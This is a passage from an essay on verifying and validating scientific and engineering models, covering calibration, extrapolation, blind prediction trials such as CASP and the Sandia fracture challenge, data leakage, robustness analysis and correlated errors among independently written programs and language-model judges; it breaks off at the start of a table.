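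A model can match experiments on each part of a system and still be wrong about the whole. Oberkampf and Trucano admit that the method relies on "linear system thinking" and becomes less useful when the parts interact strongly. In their missile example, vibration of the structure can affect where the air next to the skin becomes turbulent, and turbulent air heats the skin faster. Separate tests of a vibrating structure and of a rigid heated surface could both agree with the model and not reveal this effect.

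Even without such interactions, it is not obvious how to combine evidence about parts. The National Research Council imagines a system with 15 components that fails if any one of them does. Each component has a failure probability somewhere between 0.002 and 0.007. The system's failure probability then ranges from 0.03, if every component is at its best, to 0.10, if every component is at its worst. Treating the 15 values as independent gives a much narrower 95% range, which the Council puts at 0.060 to 0.070, though on its own assumptions it should be about 0.055 to 0.076. Either range would be far too optimistic if all the components shared a flaw, such as a bad batch of steel, because their values would then not be independent.

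### Calibration and prediction

The National Research Council uses falling balls to show how calibration can mislead. A simple model includes gravity but no air resistance, and modellers adjust g, the acceleration due to gravity, until the model fits the measured drop times. This works well for a bowling ball, which air hardly slows down, but the calibrated model gives the wrong times for a basketball and a baseball.

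Calibrating the model to the basketball would only hide the error caused by ignoring drag. With typical figures for its size, weight and drag, a basketball takes about 4.3 seconds to fall 60 metres. The model matches this if g is set to 6.5 metres per second squared, though the true value is 9.8. But the calibrated model then gives 2.5 seconds for a fall of 20 metres, when the true time is 2.2, and 5.5 seconds for a fall of 100 metres, when the true time is 6.2.

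The fit at 60 metres was no evidence for the model, because the modellers adjusted one parameter to match one number and were bound to succeed. The predictions for 20 and 100 metres had no such guarantee, and they failed. Because a prediction can fail, a successful one is stronger evidence than a calibrated fit.

A model's fit to the data used to calibrate it can still be evidence for the model. No single value of g matches the basketball's times from all three heights, so a model with one adjustable parameter that did match them would have passed a real test. The evidence is stronger when the modellers had more independent data to fit and fewer parameters to adjust. For the same reason, developers test learned models on data they kept out of training.

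Some hydrologists calibrate a model on half of their data, then test it on the other half. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, object that the model almost always does badly on the second half, and the modellers then adjust it to fit that half too, which leaves no data for an independent test. The three authors call the result "forced empirical adequacy". The fault lies in adjusting the model after the test. If the modellers reported the first result on the second half and stopped there, it would count as a genuine prediction.

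### Beyond the tested conditions

ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, distinguishes a model's validation domain, the range of conditions that experiments have covered, from its intended-use domain, where people want predictions. The ASME method estimates the model's error only at the tested conditions. *Validation Methods*, a set of conference abstracts, describes a planned supplement to the ASME standard for estimating the error at other conditions. It would fit curves through the upper and lower ends of the error ranges at the tested points and extend them. This seems reasonable between tested points, but beyond them it assumes that the error keeps following the same trend.

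The National Research Council asks how well drop tests of a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball, from heights of up to 60 metres, support a model's prediction for a softball dropped from 100 metres. A cautious modeller would trust the model only for the three tested balls between 10 and 60 metres. A bolder one would include any ball whose size and density are within the range of those three, as the softball's are. But the softball's surface also differs, and smoothness affects drag. The Council calls it an open question how much wider the prediction's uncertainty should be, and found no agreed mathematical framework for assessing extrapolations.

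The worst danger is that the model leaves out a process that hardly matters in the tests but matters a great deal in use. A close match in the tests does not reveal the omission. For example, a model of falling objects that ignores air resistance can closely match tests with bowling balls and still be badly wrong about feathers.

Weather forecasts are easier to judge because every day brings a new comparison under the conditions people care about. In the Council's example from Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of the next day's high temperatures were within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast. Assuming that tomorrow will be like today gave a margin of 14°F. People can check this accuracy without knowing how the forecasting model works.

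Opacity is therefore a minor problem when the tests closely resemble the use, but a serious one when the model is extrapolated beyond them. To trust the model for the softball, someone has to judge whether the physics changes at higher speeds and, if so, whether the model includes that change. Beisbart's super-scientist, who had checked every calculation but did not understand why the model produced its results, could not make that judgement.

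Modest extrapolation can work. In a study that the National Research Council describes, engineers wanted to predict the forces on a car's suspension when the car hits a pothole. They drove a vehicle fitted with sensors over a test track seven times and ran a commercial simulation with 65 combinations of inputs. From these they estimated the simulation's error at each point on the track. They then assumed that the error would be proportionally the same for a new type of vehicle, and corrected the simulation's predictions for that vehicle. When they later drove the new vehicle over the track, the corrected predictions proved considerably more accurate than the simulation alone. But the new vehicle was similar enough in design for the engineers to represent it in the same way. They also left verification to the software's developer, although Roy warns users not to assume that developers have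 done it.

The Council concludes that anyone who calls a model "validated" should name the quantity of interest, the accuracy and the conditions to which the claim applies, and that the label alone cannot be justified.

### The argument that validation is impossible

Oreskes and colleagues went further in 1994 and argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system at all. One of their main concerns was Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government proposed to bury nuclear waste. The Department of Energy had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". They gave three reasons why no test could establish this:

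- Natural systems are open. In a mathematical proof, people fix the meaning of every symbol, so nothing from outside can upset the result. A groundwater model needs to know how easily water moves through the rock everywhere in a region, but geologists can measure this only in some places, and usually on a much smaller scale than the model's cells. To know it perfectly, they would have to dig up the whole region.
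- Results are not unique. Different sets of assumptions can give the same output, and two wrong assumptions can cancel out without anyone noticing.
- A correct prediction does not prove a model true. Suppose a scientist promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds her at home working cannot conclude that it is raining, because she may have stayed in anyway. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent.

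They accept that observations can confirm a model to some degree, and that more varied observations confirm it more strongly. But they think models are mainly useful for guiding further research. They also cite a review of five studies that had checked earlier models' predictions. None of the models had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because it later changed unexpectedly.

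Most of the replies dispute what "validation" means. Thompson (2005), in *Verification, Validation, and Solution Quality in Computational Physics*, wanted glacier researchers to adopt methods from aerospace engineering. He accuses Oreskes and her co-authors of confusing philosophical and technical meanings. To an engineer, validation means finding out how closely a model represents reality and where it stops doing so. Engineers use it to deal with open systems and incomplete data.

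In *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) call the claim that models cannot be validated "hardly news", because statisticians have long taught that no test can prove a hypothesis true. They describe validation as trust that grows as a model survives more tests, and say that new kinds of experiment count for more than near-repeats of old ones. They add that scientists usually want approximate, large-scale answers, for which many unknown details do not matter.

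Ecologists face the same difficulty, since a forest is at least as open a system as an aquifer. Edward Rykiel, in *Testing Ecological Models* (1996), argued that validation establishes that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, not that the model is true. He thought ecologists' most common failing was leaving those requirements unstated.

These replies refute the claim that validation is impossible, at least as engineers use the word. Engineers can estimate that a model's error lies between −1 and 5 watts without assuming that the model is true. The argument from affirming the consequent is also too broad, because it applies equally to every scientific theory, as Oreskes and colleagues accept.

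The objection that model results are non-unique is harder to answer. If two groundwater models fit data from the same wells but predict different locations for the waste in 10,000 years, a better definition of validation will not help choose between them. A match supports a model only to the extent that rival models would probably have failed to match. Matching a noisy experiment is weak evidence because bad models match it too, and so is a calibrated fit that almost any model could achieve.

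### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker has made intended use a general standard for evaluating models. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), she argues that a good fit to observations may confirm that a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, but does not confirm the model itself, since everyone already knows that it is false in some respects. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she adds that adequacy depends on who will use the model, how, and in what circumstances, as well as on how well it represents its target.

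By this standard, the model without air resistance is adequate for timing a bowling ball but not a basketball. To judge whether a test supports adequacy, scientists should compare how likely the observed fit would be if the model were adequate for the purpose with how likely it would be if the model were inadequate.

Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to similar wording in a plan for Yucca Mountain. Its writers wanted a model adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations themselves were adequate. Oreskes and colleagues also worried that people might relax the criterion until the model met it. Both objections are compatible with judging a model by its purpose, but they are reasons to choose purposes and tolerances carefully, preferably before the test and with help from someone other than the modellers.

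A more serious difficulty, which Parker acknowledges, is that her standard makes climate models considerably harder to evaluate. If a model's purpose is to predict temperatures in 2100, nobody can test its adequacy directly. Scientists have to argue from its fit to past temperatures, but some models may fit the past because their modellers adjusted them to it.

### Finding the faulty part of a coupled model

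When a prediction fails, something in the model is wrong, but the failure alone does not show what. Philosophers call this problem holism, and it goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem. In *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010), Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that it is especially severe for climate models.

A climate model has modules for the atmosphere, the ocean, sea ice and so on, which different teams may have written. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that scientists cannot trace the model's failures, or its successes, to particular modules. The modules exchange results throughout the run, so an error in the simulated clouds changes the ocean's temperature, which changes the clouds again. Modellers also add fixes and tune the model to perform well as a whole, so one module may be compensating for errors in another. Replacing a poor cloud module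 with a better one could then make the whole model worse. Lenhard and Winsberg also think that each model carries the effects of early design choices that are now hard to undo, and that this helps to explain why climate models continue to disagree.

In *Verification and Validation of Simulations Against Holism* (2019), Julie Jebeile and Vincent Ardourel argue that verification and validation can limit holism by separating assumptions about computation from assumptions about the world. Manufactured solutions, for example, test the code without reference to the real climate. If the code passes, a later mismatch with observed temperatures probably doesn't come from a mistake in the parts the test covered.

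This is a good reply about the code, but it doesn't show which part of the physics is wrong. Scientists can test a cloud module separately against measurements of real clouds, as engineers do with unit problems. But a module that does well alone may still do badly when it receives slightly wrong temperatures from the ocean module. Oberkampf and Trucano's warning about strongly interacting parts therefore applies fully to climate models.

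Lenhard and Winsberg's conclusion is too strong for many engineering models. In the serpentine-inlet study, changing the grid was enough to reveal a sign that errors were cancelling. Oberkampf and Trucano believe that such cancellation is common in complex simulations but that people seldom look for it, because once a result agrees with the experiment, few want to spend more money checking it. Climate scientists can refine their grids too, but many of their formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes depend on cell size. If the fit gets worse on a finer grid, they may not be able to tell whether they have uncovered an old error or introduced a new one.

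## Blind prediction trials

In a blind prediction trial, organizers run an experiment, keep the measurements secret and ask modellers to predict them. They then compare all the predictions with the measurements. Such trials are uncommon. Boyce, Kramer and colleagues note in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* that methods for simulating materials and structures are "rarely validated against problems with an unknown outcome".

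### Why it matters when modellers see the data

Suppose a good model has a 90% chance of predicting a measurement to within 10%, and a bad model has a 20% chance. A successful blind prediction is then 4.5 times as likely with a good model as with a bad one.

Now suppose the team sees the measurement first and tries ten versions of the bad model, each with an independent 20% chance of matching. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. A good model would almost certainly match too, so it is now only about 1.1 times as likely as the bad model to produce a reported match. This can happen even to an honest team, if it keeps looking for mistakes while the results disagree and stops once they agree.

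Predicting a measurement before it is known matters because a large simulation involves many choices about grids, formulas and inputs, and readers rarely learn which alternatives the team tried and dropped. In a blind trial they do not need to know, because the team could not have picked the alternatives that best matched the result. The order would make no difference for a model with nothing left to adjust, since a model fits a measurement equally well whichever came first. Blind trials also reveal failures that a team working alone might never have published.

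A poor model can still do well by luck when many teams enter. If 20 poor models each have a 10% chance of landing close to the measurement, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. The winner of a single trial therefore needs to do well again before anyone relies on it.

### A turbine in a giant wind tunnel

In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) tested a wind turbine with a 10-metre rotor in a NASA wind tunnel built for full-size aircraft. *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) describes the blind comparison that followed. Thirty experts from 18 organizations, all given the same detailed description of the turbine, used 19 modelling tools to predict its behaviour in up to 20 cases.

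The easiest case was a steady wind of 7 metres per second blowing straight at the rotor. At that speed, no part of the blades stalls, meaning the air flows over them without breaking away. Even so, predictions of power ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured value, and predictions of the force bending the blades ranged from 85% to 150%.

Errors in the wind speed cannot explain this. The tunnel typically kept the wind within 0.1 metres per second of the intended speed. Because the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, an error that size would change the power by only about 4%.

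At a wind speed of 20 metres per second, when most of the blade stalls, the predicted power ranged from 30% to 250% of the measured value. One European participant said manufacturers there had been moving away from turbines that rely on stall to limit their power, because the loads were so hard to predict.

Some predictions of the total were about right only because modellers had overestimated the forces near the hub and underestimated them further out. A designer who used those estimates to shape a blade would have put material in the wrong places.

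One program did much better than the rest, even in deep stall. It solved the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions, but it took days to run one case and could handle only wind blowing straight at the front of the rotor. Its user said it had given poor results for some other blade profiles. The trial was therefore good evidence that the program could model this turbine accurately, but weak evidence that it could do so for a new one.

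### Smaller turbines, from 2011 to 2025

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology began a series of blind tests in 2011 with model turbines about a metre across. In the first test, predictions of turbulence in the wake (the disturbed air behind the rotor) differed by several orders of magnitude.

The third test, in 2013, put a second turbine half in the wake of the first. *Performance and wake development behind two in-line and offset model wind turbines* (Sætran, Krogstad and Adaramola, 2014) reports that the five groups' predictions for the second turbine varied by more than 50% in some conditions. Two groups had simulated the airflow down to the surface of the blades, which should require less guesswork, but one predicted consistently high power and the other generally low power. Sætran and colleagues suspect that the two groups' turbulence formulas or grids caused the difference.

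For the fifth test, in 2017, the organizers turned the front turbine 30° away from the wind (yaw), which pushed its wake sideways so that it hit only part of the turbine behind. Mühle, Schottler and colleagues (2018), in *Blind test comparison on the wake behind a yawed wind turbine*, give the scatter in predicted power as ±19% for the yawed turbine and ±49% for the one behind. The plus-or-minus signs are a little misleading, because nearly all the errors were overestimates:

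| Team | Source of the forces on the blades | Error for yawed turbine | Error for turbine behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTH, Sweden | Wind tunnel data for the blade profile | −2.3% | 0.0% |
| Siemens | Simulated flow around the blades | +14.2% | +10.5% |
| Politecnico di Milano | Computed data for the blade profile | +16.8% | +43.6% |
| Universidad de la República, Uruguay | Computed data for the blade profile | +18.5% | +48.9% |

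Mühle and colleagues attribute KTH's success to its use of measured data. This is plausible, because the computed data differ considerably from measurements when air meets the blade at a steep angle. But KTH also used about 58 million grid cells, compared with 4.1 million in Milan and 0.7 million in Uruguay, so the trial cannot show how much the measured data alone helped.

KTH's exactly correct prediction of the second turbine's power was also probably partly luck. The team overestimated the power available in the wake at that distance by 15.6% and underestimated the force pushing the second turbine backwards by 15.3%, so some of its errors must have cancelled. The clearer sign of progress was that the teams now generally predicted the wake's turbulence well.

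In a newer European project, five groups simulated two turbines, one behind the other. *A blind test on wind turbine wake modelling* (Chondromatidis, Pappa and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first phase of a blind test, but the measurements were already public. One group came within 5.8% of the measurements for the front turbine and 6.9% for the rear one, though it submitted only one operating point for each. Others missed by much more, so they evidently had not tuned their models until the results fitted, but outsiders cannot tell how much the groups tuned. The second phase is blind, and the organizers were still withholding its measurements when they published the paper.

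### Tearing a printed steel bar

Sandia National Laboratories in the United States runs blind trials in which teams predict how a piece of metal will tear. The third, issued in 2017, used 3D-printed steel bars with holes and an internal cavity that ordinary machining could not produce. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) compares predictions from 21 teams with tests of 19 bars at two laboratories. Seven teams came from one university course and shared some information, so there were fewer than 21 independent attempts.

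Every team correctly predicted where the bar would crack. Predicting the force needed to stretch it was harder, especially after the metal had begun to fail:

| Stretch | Measured force | Lowest prediction | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 7.9 kN | 7.5 kN | 9.4 kN |
| 0.50 mm | 8.2 kN | 4.8 kN | 9.9 kN |
| 0.75 mm | 8.2 kN | 0.6 kN | 9.4 kN |
| 1.00 mm | 6.5 kN | 0.03 kN | 9.0 kN |

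At 1 mm, some teams predicted that the bar would already have broken, while others predicted that it would still be near full strength. Only two teams' force predictions stayed within the measured range throughout. Both teams had carefully calibrated detailed models of the metal and used small elements. But even they did not necessarily predict how much the metal stretched at particular points on the surface, so their success in predicting the overall force does not show that they could predict local stretching.

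Twelve teams also estimated how much the results would vary from one bar to the next, but their estimates were poor. Only three of the 40 predicted ranges for the force came within 10% of the measured width, and most were too wide. The ranges for local stretching tended to be too narrow. More elaborate statistical methods did not reliably give better ranges, probably because the underlying prediction was often wrong.

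Kramer and colleagues also print revised predictions from a few teams. One team first predicted a force of 5.0 kN at 1 mm, which was 23% too low, then revised it to 6.4 kN, which was 1% too low. The revision may have corrected a real mistake, but a paper that reported only the second figure would have made the model look far more trustworthy than the team's blind prediction justified.

### Separating the model from its user

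A blind trial tests a model and the person using it together. This is realistic, because an engineer always has to make choices when using a model. But a company that buys a program because of its good trial results may not get equally good results itself, because it does not get the expert who produced them.

NREL's description of the turbine included several sets of wind tunnel data for the blade's profile, and NREL deliberately let each modeller decide which to use and how to adjust them for a rotating blade. The participants thought these decisions probably caused much of the disagreement at a wind speed of 7 metres per second. Three of the groups used the same package of aerodynamic routines, AeroDyn, so comparing their results might have shown how much depended on the user, but NREL published the results without names to spare the participants embarrassment.

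Two of the Sandia teams, I and K, can be roughly compared because they used the same technique for letting a crack cut through the grid, the same kinds of rule for when a crack starts and grows, and the same calibration tests. At 1 mm, Team I predicted 5.2 kN and Team K 8.3 kN. Their equations were much the same, so most of this gap must come from how the teams applied them. For example, Team I's elements were 0.3 mm across and Team K's were 0.15 mm. Either team might have found the problem before the bars were torn by doing a grid-refinement study.

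To measure user effects properly, organizers would need to have several people use the same program and each person use several programs. It is easier to take some choices away from the users, as the drag prediction workshops of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) have done for airliners. *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model*, Tinoco and Keye's summary of the seventh workshop, held in 2022, explains that the workshops aim to assess how well flow solvers work as practical tools for predicting the forces on an aircraft, especially drag.

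The first workshop was not blind, because measurements of its aircraft shape from three wind tunnels were already public. Eighteen participants submitted 38 solutions from 13 programs. In a statistical analysis, the drag predictions for a fixed amount of lift had a spread of 270 counts, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001. That spread is nearly as large as an airliner's entire drag in cruise, which is typically less than about 300 counts.

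Morrison's *Statistical Analysis of CFD Solutions from the Fourth AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* reports that the fourth workshop, in 2009, introduced a new shape and that participants used a variety of grids. In the fifth, in 2012, they worked from a common series of grids, according to Morrison's *Statistical Analysis of CFD Solutions from the Fifth AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop*. If two programs use the same grid and the same turbulence formula but calculate different drag, the cause must be the numerical method, a mistake in the code or some other setting. This comparison doesn't need any measurement, so it is useful even when a workshop is not blind, but it cannot show whether the drag that the programs agree on is right.

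### AlphaFold and the protein structure contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested whether people can predict that shape from the amino acid sequence. The organizers collect protein sequences from laboratories that have just worked out the proteins' structures, or soon will, but have not published them. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors score them.

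The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and work out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages, so 50, 80, 95 and 100 would give a score of about 81. The organizers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

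In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4. Its median was 87 for the hardest proteins, those with no similar known structure. The best median in that category two years earlier was below 60. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a typical error of about 1 ångström in the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

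This was much stronger evidence than one good result in a wind tunnel, because luck could not produce a high median over dozens of different proteins. AlphaFold 2 could not have memorized the answers either, since they were not in any public database. One protein's structure was still unknown to everyone. The biologist Andrei Lupas and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to work it out from X-ray data, and with AlphaFold 2's prediction they did it in half an hour. Biologists were therefore justified in accepting the model, although they could not follow how it reached its predictions.

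The contest has also shown where AlphaFold's successors are weak. In the 2024 round, the assessors found that at least one team had succeeded on each protein domain (a part that folds on its own), and they considered predicting single domains a nearly solved problem. But more than 30% of the multi-protein complexes were very difficult, and each team typically got only about a quarter of these right. Most teams built on AlphaFold-Multimer or the newer AlphaFold 3. The best ones beat the standard versions by generating huge numbers of candidate structures, but they often failed to pick out the best candidate. Predictions for RNA were also poor when no similar structure was available as a template.

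Antibodies attached to their targets were especially hard to predict. AlphaFold draws on related proteins from many species, in which amino acids that touch each other tend to change together as the proteins evolve. An antibody develops within one person's or animal's immune system, so it has no such shared history with its target. One team got more than 60% of these cases right by relying mainly on a different method. AlphaFold's excellent score for single proteins therefore does not justify trusting its predictions of how an antibody binds.

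### Held-out data and leakage

Few fields have anything like CASP. Most developers of learned models instead test them on their own held-out data. This takes few resources and can cover thousands of cases, but the developers have the answers throughout. If information about the test cases gets into training (data leakage), the score will be too high.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 70% of scans from new patients but every scan from patients in its training data. If 40% of the test scans come from patients in the training data, it will score 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70, or 82%. At a hospital that treats only new patients, it will classify 70% of scans correctly.

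*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's updated online list covered 30 fields and 648 papers. These counts show that leakage is common and that peer reviewers often miss it. They do not measure the share of all papers affected, because the list includes only fields where somebody looked for leakage and found it.

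Kapoor and Narayanan describe three broad kinds of leakage:

- The training and test data overlap or influence each other, as with the repeated patients.
- The model uses information that it should not have. A model that predicts high blood pressure, for example, might use the fact that a patient already takes drugs for it.
- The test cases differ from those that people care about. For example, a model meant to forecast the future might train on later years and be tested on earlier ones.

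Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars. Several had reported that complex learned models did much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the filled-in values contained information about the answers. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than the simple ones.

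Developers can make a held-out test more like a blind trial by letting someone else keep the answers and by submitting predictions only once. Repeated submissions allow them to tune the model to the test, even if they never see the answers. Testing on data collected after training is safer still, since a model trained in January cannot have learned from a scan taken in March. However, new scans from the same hospital will not show how the model performs at other hospitals.

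## Agreement among varied models and stress tests

Modellers can also look for errors by changing the model and checking whether its result still holds. Ecologists especially need this method because they have no equations as trustworthy as those of fluid flow, and every model they write contains assumptions they know to be false. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating one problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models all give a similar result, it probably comes from the shared assumption and not from the simplifications. Levins called such a result a robust theorem.

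Some results fail this test. A standard equation for population growth implies that species with a higher natural growth rate have smaller populations on average. Levins showed that adding a single term for deaths caused by outside predators can reverse this result, and concluded that nobody should assert it as a biological fact.

### A pesticide that helps the pest

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned Levins's idea into a procedure. His example starts from the simplest model of predators and prey, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently:

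dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey's growth rate is r, the predators' death rate is m, a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators per catch. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a result that varied models share. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a and V = m/(ab). If r = 0.6, m = 0.3, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are 60 predators and 300 prey. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, say to 0.5 and 0.4. The averages become 50 predators and 400 prey, so the poison leaves more prey than before. Now suppose that the habitat can feed at most 1,000 prey. The first model's endless cycles of boom and bust disappear, but the pesticide still raises the prey from 300 to 400, while the predators fall from 42 to 30.
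2. Find the structure that produces the result. In these models, the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey.
3. Link the two in a conditional statement about real animals. Other things being equal, if a predator and its prey control each other in this way, a pesticide that kills both will increase the prey and reduce the predators.
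4. Vary the models further to find out what breaks the link. Weisberg reports that it survives when each predator can eat only a limited amount.

The conditional alone isn't enough to predict what will happen in a particular orchard. A farmer would also need evidence that the insects there control each other in this way and that nothing else interferes.

### Two simulated influenza epidemics

Durán and Formanek's example of robustness is *Comparing large-scale computational approaches to epidemic modeling* (Ajelli, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2010), which compares two models of an epidemic in Italy. One simulates 57 million individual Italians in their households, schools and workplaces. The other, GLEaM, divides Italy into 39 areas around airports and treats people of the same age group in an area as interchangeable. The team ran each model 50 times for each of three values of R<sub>0</sub>,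 the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

The epidemic most often peaked two to four days later in GLEaM than in the other model. The models agreed less well on how many people fell ill:

| Share of people infected | R<sub>0</sub> = 1.5 | R<sub>0</sub> = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population, individual-based model | 26% | 49% |
| Whole population, GLEaM | 36% | 56% |
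| Over-60s, individual-based model | 16% | 35% |
| Over-60s, GLEaM | 28% | 49% |

At the lower R<sub>0</sub>, the gap for the whole population is 10 percentage points, or about 5.7 million people.

The agreement on timing supports a conditional claim like Weisberg's. Both models assume that people become infectious two days after infection and stay so for three days, and that a third of cases have no symptoms. GLEaM also supplied the other model with its infected travellers from abroad. So if a disease behaves and arrives in this way, the date of the peak hardly depends on how finely the model represents people's contacts. Durán and Formanek extend the conclusion to real epidemics, but Ajelli and colleagues did not compare their results with one. If the real infectious period were five days, both models could be wrong.

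The disagreement about size is informative too, because the team could trace it to an assumption. GLEaM assumes that everyone of a given age in an area mixes evenly, which spreads the infection to more people. *The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease* found a similar bias with a different pair of models. Ajelli and colleagues suggest that the correct size lies between their two figures, since the gap narrows as R<sub>0</sub> rises. But this shows only that contact patterns matter less when a disease is very infectious. If both models overestimated how easily people catch the disease, the correct size could be below both figures.

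### Can false models support a true conclusion?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993. If scientists know that at least one of their models is true, whatever all the models imply must be true. But scientists usually turn to robustness analysis when they know every model is false, and false models can all imply the same falsehood. For example, ten models that ignore air resistance will all predict that a feather falls as fast as a hammer.

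Levins replied that a model is rarely just true or false, because it combines a core that may be true with simplifications that are not. If a result follows from the core together with each of several simplifications, and those simplifications cover all the possibilities, the result follows from the core alone. Modellers never cover all the possibilities, but trying a wider range gives them more reason to think that the result doesn't depend on the simplifications. The ten models of the feather fail by this standard because they all make the same assumption about air.

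Weisberg concedes that robustness analysis finds the conditional but does not confirm it. Scientists are confident in the conditional, he argues, because similar equations have described real populations well in the past.

In a 2025 paper, McLoone, Orzack and Sober argue that a derivation is only a logical truth. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical truth, so learning that another model gives the same result should not change that reasoner's confidence in anything. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that scientists don't know in advance what their assumptions imply. When they derive a result without an assumption they thought it might need, they can reasonably become more confident that the models' shared core produces it.

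This answer is especially good for simulations, since nobody can tell what a billion-cell model implies without running it. But Lehtinen agrees with Orzack and Sober that deriving a result again adds no observations. Robustness can show that a prediction depends on the core, in which case measurements that support the core also support the prediction. Without such measurements, the modeller has so far learned only about the models.

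### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Levins wanted models to be independent, but models written by different people may still share mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this for ordinary programs in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority result. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 100 million.

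Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The organizers told them not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared each version's 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

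Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

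Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference for the angles in question, but the cosine barely changes near zero. An angle of 0.001 radians has a cosine of 0.9999995, which rounds to 1, the cosine of zero, when a computer works to six figures. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. The shared faults occurred in programs from both universities, so local teaching does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make similar mistakes.

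Voting would still have greatly reduced failures. By their counts, a single program picked at random fails about 700 times in a million cases. If three are picked at random, at least two fail on the same case about 37 times in a million. If the programs failed independently, this would happen about once in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the benefit of voting more than thirtyfold.

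The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the experiment covered only one task. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. Still, it is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that programs fail independently, which is hard to prove. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption for programs that must be extremely reliable. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in 100 million cases, testers would need about 300 million cases without a joint failure.

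The experiment also affects how much engineers can learn by comparing two solvers. Developers found a fault behind every disagreement between Hatton's seismic packages that the researchers followed up. A disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong, but two programs can agree and still share a mistake that both teams found easy to make.

### How many independent models a group is worth

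For numerical estimates, a short calculation shows how much shared error costs. Suppose that n models estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance s<sup>2</sup>, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has variance:

s<sup>2</sup> × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent models would have variance s<sup>2</sup>/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

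m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, m is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more models barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Even 1.9 is too high if all the models share a constant bias. A correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together around their averages, so it stays the same if every model's result is, say, 5% too high.

Language models have revived these questions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost used to be a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program, but people have started to experiment with it now that language models write programs cheaply. Developers also use panels of language models to grade answers, on the theory that several judges are safer than one.

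Recent measurements suggest that the panels are much smaller than they look. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine models that acted as judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked up to 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. The formula gives the effective numbers in the last column:

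| Source | Models | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
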